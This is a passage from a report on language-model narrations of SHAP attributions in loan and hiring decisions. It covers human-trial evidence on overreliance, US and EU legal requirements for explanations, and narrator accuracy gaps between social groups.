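| Learning from examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that narrations are useless. In the fourth experiment, for example, the data are consistent with anything from a 25% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to more than a fourfold increase. Readers with narrations scored 39.2% in the first experiment and 47.9% in the second, although both experiments used the same task and the same kinds of information. That gap is larger than any effect of narration in the table.

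The error-judging task may also have been a poor test. In 29 of the 60 weeks the error was between 5% and 15%, so a reader who always chose that answer would have scored 48%, slightly better than any group in the first two experiments. SHAP values show what moved a forecast away from the average, not how far the forecast is from the actual value, so even a perfect narration of them might not have helped.

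The irrelevant narrations raised confidence about as much as the correct ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.81 without a narration, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with one about a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text mattered more than its content. The readers had the correct SHAP values in the same prompt, so they could have noticed the mismatch. But the increases were small, and the one for irrelevant narrations was not quite significant (p = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding a narration to the SHAP values and the model's accuracy figures did not significantly raise confidence.

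The fifth experiment produced the clearest result. The researchers corrupted the figures for recent electricity use, making them too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones. They reran the forecasting model and SHAP on the corrupted figures and had the narrators describe the output. The readers then labeled each forecast reliable or unreliable.

| Inputs | Labelled unreliable without narration | Labelled unreliable with narration |
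|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 1.7% |

Narrations made people half as likely to detect unreliable forecasts. The narrations described the SHAP values faithfully, and the SHAP values correctly described how the model had processed false inputs. The same could happen at the bank if a clerk typed an income of 480,000 instead of 48,000. A narration might then report that a high income had greatly lowered the risk, and checking it against the SHAP table would not reveal the typing error.

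The narrations also made readers less likely to question normal forecasts. A standard measure of how well someone tells two groups apart is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of corrupted cases labelled unreliable, *F* is the share of normal cases labelled unreliable, and *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve. The result is about 1.1 both with and without narrations. The readers were therefore about as good at telling the two groups apart, but they had become more reluctant to call any forecast unreliable. For a bank, the harm is the same either way, because more bad predictions get through.

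GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are also old models, and people may react differently. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be larger with people, who tend to be more easily swayed by fluent text, but they did not test this.

### What happens with human readers

The human trial closest to the bank's situation is *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications. They decided first, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. The model was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction. The other four groups could also use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through different interfaces.

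| Interface | Switched when the model was right | Kept a right answer when the model was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat that refers to the person's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Chat with a language model | 48% | 11% | 63% |

People in all four explanation groups abandoned correct answers significantly more often than those who saw only the prediction. Only users of the basic scripted chat became significantly better at accepting correct predictions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the explanations mostly made people rely on the model more without helping them judge when to rely on it.

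The dashboard accounts for much of this change without any language model. It cut the share of right answers that people kept after wrong advice from 57% to 29%. The language model chat cut it to 11%, which was significantly lower than with the dashboard but not significantly lower than the 23% with the scripted chat. The two chats differed in more than wording, because the language model chat let people type their own questions. The researchers added the language model chat group after registering their plan, and each person saw only about three wrong predictions.

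In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of the explanations. GPT-4o predicted people's incomes and students' results, and justified each prediction in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The 320 participants saw the same kinds of cases, with the prediction either alone or accompanied by a justification in one of these styles.

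Explanations affected how often people followed GPT-4o, but not people's accuracy. The neutral style increased reliance significantly, and the persuasive style's effect was nearly significant. The extreme style had less effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. A further analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where GPT-4o was wrong, so a bank can't assume that a plain, factual tone will prevent overreliance. But these explanations were GPT-4o's justifications of its own predictions, so they don't show how people respond to a faithful account of SHAP values.

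Medical training does not remove the problem. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had 85 doctors and medical students judge 80 chest X-rays each, with advice that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with only the written explanation than with both, and 6.2 points less accurate than with only the heatmap. Over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four formats.

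Radiologists had also rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. When the advice was wrong but the text was mostly correct, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the advice than with no explanation. True statements about a patient can make a wrong conclusion more convincing. A narrator's added reasons may have the same effect, so checking that they are true of borrowers in general might not prevent overreliance. The written explanations in this trial imitated radiology reports and did not narrate the heatmaps.

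Readers may not turn to an explanation when they most need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked during simulated treatment decisions. They looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not spend more time on the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. The attention physicians gave the explanations did not match how useful they said the explanations were.

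Explanations can also be written to mislead. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes an experiment in which more than 200 people saw advice with either ordinary or deliberately misleading explanations, and most based their trust on the explanation itself. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones. A company could exploit this by instructing its narrator to defend every decision.

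Not every trial found greater reliance. In *From Text to Trust*, 284 people predicted incomes or reoffending with help from a model. For some of them, GPT-4 wrote a reason why each feature might have led to the prediction, without seeing any explanation of the model. These reasons did not significantly change accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. People may have ignored them, since reading seven or eight reasons for each case takes effort.

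### The case that explanations help

Relying on a model too little also does harm. A loan officer who can't interpret a SHAP chart may reject a sound prediction, and a readable narration could prevent that. A faithful narration could also reveal a bad reason for a prediction, as the word "Posting" revealed the flaw in the newsgroup classifier.

The best evidence for more use of good advice comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studied advice based on several types of data. Written explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they followed rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, which could be chance. If both changes are real, the explanations improve accuracy whenever the advice is right more than about a third of the time, because

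$$4.7\,p>2.3\,(1-p)\quad\text{when}\quad p>0.33$$

This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, although wrongly refusing a loan and wrongly granting one have different consequences. It also doesn't show that readers became better at recognising good advice, and the paper warns against that interpretation. Explanations multiplied the odds of following right advice by 1.26 and wrong advice by about 1.10, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. These results are consistent with explanations making readers more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong, which the sentence "This model is usually right" might also do.

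Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) removed that advantage in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by showing people answers to eight difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
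| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 4. These figures are more favourable than the study's conclusion that such arguments persuade people without informing them. The model's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers without increasing acceptance of wrong ones. But each group had only 25 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

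A reader can check the steps in mathematical reasoning, but a loan officer can't tell from a narration whether the applicant will repay. The narration helps the officer spot a bad prediction only if the reason given for it looks wrong, and a reason added by the language model can make that harder to notice.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary readers can use written explanations well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites work by Schmitt and colleagues (2024) in which such explanations helped laypeople detect untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists. The same work also found overreliance.

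Narrated attributions have not been shown to make people rely on a model too much. A trial that tests this has to include wrong predictions and count how often people follow them. Applicants need a different measure, because they don't make the decision. For them, overreliance would mean accepting a wrong refusal they could have contested, and none of these trials measured that.

### Remedies for overreliance

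Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning for unusual inputs before the narration. Ordinary code could compare each input with the training data, so the warning wouldn't depend on the narrator detecting a problem. In their experiment, the narrators described the corrupted cases as if they were normal, despite their extensive background knowledge of seasons and heating.

The comparison has to suit the data. Low electricity use is normal in summer, so a check against the whole year's range could miss a suspiciously low figure in January. The bank's code would need to look for unusual combinations, such as a very high income in a low-paid job. Nobody has tested whether such a warning would restore the suspicion that narrations reduce. Evidence on simpler signals is mixed. Marusich and colleagues cite their earlier finding that information about a model's uncertainty improved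 people's decisions, while Palod and colleagues cite a study in which confidence scores improved trust but not decisions.

Asking people to decide before they see the model's prediction is easy to add, but it isn't enough. Everyone in the loan trial decided first, and those with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the model was wrong. The trial had no group that saw the prediction immediately, so deciding first may have helped somewhat. One of the scripted chats also asked people to compare their own reasons with the model's, but this did not significantly improve reliance either. The same paper cites earlier studies in which overreliance fell after a tutorial on a model's limitations or when the interface made people think harder about the model's advice.

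In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments on both sides, although the sample was too small to be sure of the benefit. A SHAP table already contains material for such arguments. For the bank's applicant, the narration can state that income lowered the predicted risk, which is evidence against a refusal, and the narrator doesn't need to add a reason. Weaker narrators often reverse the direction of such features, so the bank would have to check the directions first.

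In *Fool Me Once?*, doctors who saw both a heatmap and text did better than those who saw only text when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice. A SHAP chart may not have the same effect on loan officers, since the dashboard also increased overreliance.

Li and colleagues tried showing fewer reasons. They trained a model of how people respond to GPT-4's reasons and used it to choose which ones to display. Their program first estimated the best decision by combining the prediction with the judgement that a person would probably make alone. It then scored each reason *r* by how much it would move the reader towards that decision:

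$$U(r)=\log\frac{P(\text{target decision after reading }r)}{P(\text{target decision before reading }r)}$$

The program also accounted for which reasons it could show next, and stopped when more text was unlikely to help. In a second experiment, people who saw the selected reasons made significantly more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions than people who received reasons in other ways.

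This is the most promising result for accuracy, but the method conflicts with faithful narration because the program chooses reasons for their effect on the reader. It could leave out the feature that contributed most to the prediction. A bank could use the method to help staff make decisions, but it would still need a separate, complete account of what the model did.

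## Are narrations accurate enough for legally required explanations, and for all groups alike?

A narration that reverses or omits a main reason can break the US rule on credit refusals, and would probably not meet either European rule on explaining automated decisions. None of these rules requires the reasons that narrators add from general knowledge. In a study that compared narrations across social groups, weaker narrators made more errors about some groups than others.

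### Credit refusals in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, rejected applicants are entitled to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary on Regulation B adds several rules that matter for narrations:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered.
- If a scoring system made the decision, the lender may give only factors that the system scored, and can't leave out a principal one.
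- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.

For the bank's applicant, the notice could list just the loan amount, the length of the credit history and renting. A narration fails if it gives income as a reason for the refusal, because income lowered the predicted risk. It also fails if it omits the loan amount. Regulation B doesn't require the reasons to be ranked, so swapping the order of credit history and renting would matter less. The bank doesn't need to add that a short history gives little evidence of reliable repayment.

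Even a faithful narration can fail to meet legal requirements. Under Regulation B, a notice is insufficient if it says only that the applicant missed a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards. In Pratama and Tseng's credit model, a notice that gave the lender's internal loan grade as the reason would match the attributions but come close to being insufficient in this way.

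The commentary also allows more than one way of selecting reasons. A lender may compare the applicant with all applicants, or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The choice can change whether a feature such as income counts for or against the applicant, so the narrator's input needs to specify which comparison the lender uses.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on a standard checklist when its reasons didn't accurately or specifically identify the actual reasons for the decision. According to Cooley's *CFPB Mandates Additional Specificity in Adverse Action Communications* (2023),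 the second circular treated "purchasing history" as too vague and called for details such as the type of goods. Mogilnicki and Stein argued in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials At Odds With Existing Law* (2023) that this conflicted with existing law.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents, in May 2025. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and notes that guidance is generally non-binding. The withdrawal didn't change the statute or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. How detailed those reasons must be is now more open to argument. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, advises lawyers on using the withdrawn documents in court. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB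 issued a new Circular 2026-03 in May 2026. That report is unconfirmed, and the circular it describes closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03.

Regulation B excuses some inadvertent mechanical, electronic and clerical errors in notices if the lender had procedures reasonably designed to avoid them and corrects the error as soon as possible after discovering it. It is unclear whether a narrator's error in reversing the direction of a feature's effect would qualify, but a bank that sent narrations without checking them would have a weak case.

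### Automated decisions in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

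The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, the company must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

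This judgment favours prose over a bare SHAP table, but a narration that reverses the direction of a feature's effect doesn't describe what the model actually applied and could lead the applicant to contest the wrong point. The Court's suggestion resembles a counterfactual, which a SHAP narration doesn't contain, so the bank would have to run its model again to provide one.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) also covers decisions a person makes based on an AI system's output. It applies to most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, employment and education. People can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A SHAP narration covers only part of this, because SHAP values don't show whether a loan officer reviewed the case or could have overruled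 the model.

It is uncertain when this right takes effect. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments that the Council of the European Union (2026) and the European Parliament adopted in June didn't change Article 86. But they postponed to 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date.

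The right to an explanation may already exist, because Article 86 refers to systems listed in Annex III and that list is in force. Another reading is that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Article 111 supports the second reading, because it exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the rules begin unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The bank's current model might therefore remain exempt even after December 2027, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

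| Duty | A main reason is reversed or omitted | A reason is added for a feature that did count |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | Fails | Not required, and its effect on a correct notice is unclear |
| GDPR | Probably fails, because the text doesn't describe what the model applied | Unclear |
| Article 86 | Probably fails, because a false account is hard to call meaningful | Unclear |

Only the conclusion about reversed or omitted reasons under Regulation B follows directly from the official text. The rest is legal argument, and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment was not about a language model's narration. An added reason is riskier when it introduces a factor the model never used, such as credit card debt, because Regulation B then prohibits it.

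None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate. Each applicant is separately entitled to an explanation, so a bank can't answer a complaint about a false reason by showing that most of its narrations are correct. If 8% to 20% of narrations contain an error, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores suggest, they are not accurate enough to send without a check. Many of those errors are swapped ranks, though, so the share that would violate Regulation B is smaller.

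Letting a language model make the credit decision and explain it wouldn't avoid the problem. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* that three small models' own explanations often didn't match the models' SHAP values.

### Do all groups receive equally good narrations?

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens looked for differences between social groups. They used 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 each from data on German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and US law school applicants. The prediction models didn't use protected attributes such as sex, age, race and health. Five narrators described each decision under three conditions.

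| Protected attributes in the prompt | What the condition helps to show |
|---|---|
| Disclosed | Whether groups receive different narrations |
| Withheld | Whether the difference remains when the narrator can't see the person's group |
| One attribute swapped, such as "woman" for "man" | Whether the label alone changes the text |

The researchers compared the narrations' accuracy, coverage (which features the narrations mentioned) and tone. After correcting for multiple tests, they found 59 significant differences: 19 in accuracy, 34 in coverage and 6 in tone. Some of the clearest differences follow.

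| Measure | Narrator | One group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction for the main feature (employees) | GPT-4o mini | Women: 36.5% | Men: 70.2% |
| Correct direction for the main feature (employees) | GPT-4o mini | Aged 21–30: 34.1% | Aged 31 or over: 67.3% |
| Main feature correctly identified (credit) | GPT-4o mini | Women: 65% | Men: 90% |
| Correct directions, attributes withheld (students) | Ministral 14B | Poor health: 55.7% | Good health: 74.5% |
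| Race or gender mentioned (law school) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Non-white: 38% | White: 12% |
| Health mentioned (students) | GPT-4o mini | Poor health: 27.9% | Good health: 1.8% |
| Tone, from −1 to 1 (students) | GPT-4.1 | Boys: 0.37 | Girls: 0.44 |

The first row shows a large effect, with the odds that GPT-4o mini gave the right direction about a quarter as high for women as for men.

### How a narrator can disadvantage women without considering gender

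The gap between men and women arose mostly because GPT-4o mini tended to present one to five years of work experience as a disadvantage, although it counted in employees' favour. This mistake affected women about twice as often because 53% of them had this much experience, compared with 26% of the men.

If a narrator's errors depend only on feature values, the error rate for group *g* is

$$E_g=\sum_v P(v\mid g)\,e(v)$$

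Here *P(v | g)* is the share of the group with value *v*, and *e(v)* is the chance that the narrator misdescribes that value. This chance is the same for everyone with a given value, but the groups' error rates differ because their members have different values. GPT-4o mini reversed this value in 95% of cases. If work experience were everyone's main feature, that alone would produce an error rate of about 50% for women and 25% for men. This difference of 25 percentage points would account for most of the 34-point gap observed.

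The swapped prompts support this explanation. Younger employees also tended to have little experience, and GPT-4o mini was right about the main feature for only 34% of them. When the researchers changed only their age label, to older, accuracy was 32%. It was about twice as high for employees who really were older.

Withholding protected attributes therefore doesn't reliably fix accuracy gaps, and it sometimes made them worse. GPT-4o mini's accuracy in stating women's feature values fell from 95.6% to 84.2% when the attributes were withheld. Using a more accurate narrator removed the gaps. None of the 19 accuracy differences involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

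### Differences caused by disclosing the attribute

Claude Sonnet 4.6's narrations differed in coverage between groups. It often told law school applicants that race and gender had played no role in the decision, and it did so about three times as often for non-white applicants as for white ones. When the researchers relabelled non-white applicants as white, the share told this fell from 38% to 10%, so the label caused the difference.

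The disclaimer is true, but it takes up some of the 250 words allowed. Narrations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it didn't. The dataset had only three such features, so the loss was less than half a feature per narration. The disclaimer might also reassure some applicants and make others suspicious, but the study had no human readers.

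The differences in tone were small too. The researchers counted positive and negative words from a standard list and calculated

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{pos}}-n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}$$

A score of 0.44 means that 72% of the listed words were positive, and 0.37 means 68.5%. Relabelling girls as boys lowered their score from 0.44 to 0.36, and the gap between girls and boys was no longer significant when the prompt did not state sex. The label therefore affected GPT-4.1's wording, though readers may not notice the difference.

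Withholding the attributes removed most of the differences in coverage and tone. Some of the remaining differences may be reasonable. For example, narrators mentioned an applicant's university grades more often when the grades were good, and women had good grades more often.

### How strong is this evidence?

The work experience example is convincing because the groups, the swapped prompts and the texts all point to the same cause. The total of 59 differences is less informative. The researchers corrected for multiple tests separately within many small batches, so some findings could still be due to chance, and they found no clear mechanism for 6 of the 19 accuracy differences. The total also counts some effects more than once. For example, Claude's disclaimers count as mentions of race, as mentions of gender and in a combined measure.

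The study could also have missed real differences between groups. Only the two most expensive models showed no significant difference, and only when the attributes were withheld. But most groups had about 50 people, and at that size even mistakes about 1 of 50 women and 6 of 50 men would not be a significant difference (p = 0.11).

The researchers worry that institutions with less money will give applicants less accurate explanations. Price is probably a minor obstacle, since a 3,000-token prompt and a 400-token reply would cost less than one cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the rates they list. Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because a bank that won't send applicants' data to an outside company has to run the narrating model itself, and the small models that are easiest to run were the least accurate.

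### What a lender or employer should record

A reviewer investigating a complaint must be able to trace each sentence of the narration back to the decision. Liput advises lenders to document how a model's output becomes an explanation for the consumer, so that fair-lending reviewers can check it independently. For a narrated SHAP table, the lender should keep the following:

| Record | Question it answers |
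|---|---|
| Applicant's data, model version, prediction and threshold | Can the bank reproduce the decision? |
| Explanation method, baseline and all SHAP values | Did the prompt leave out a main reason? |
| Full prompt, narrator version and settings | Did the narrator see protected attributes, or have instructions to add reasons? |
| Every draft and the exact text sent | What did the applicant read? |
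| Extracted claims, check results and any human edits | Did the bank miss an error or ignore a warning? |

An employer needs the same records for hiring and promotion decisions. Saving the narration itself is essential because the language model can produce a different one from the same prompt, and its provider may withdraw that version of the model. For consumer credit, Regulation B already requires lenders to keep the application and the stated reasons for 25 months. It doesn't mention prompts or automatic checks, but keeping the prompts and check results for the same period would help a bank show that it had reasonable procedures.

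Under the amended AI Act, authorities in the EU that enforce equality law can also request some of this documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can obtain it from the company using the system. The records contain personal data, so the bank also needs to limit who can see them and how long it keeps them.

The bank can use the same records to look for group differences, but US lenders generally can't ask about race or sex outside mortgage lending. They can still swap attributes in test prompts to see whether a label changes the text. Accuracy gaps come from feature values, so the bank can test for them instead by calculating the narrator's error rate for each value, such as a short credit history, without knowing any applicant's group. In the EU, the amended Act allows companies to process sensitive data such as race and health when this is strictly necessary to detect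 and correct bias, so they may also be able to compare groups directly.
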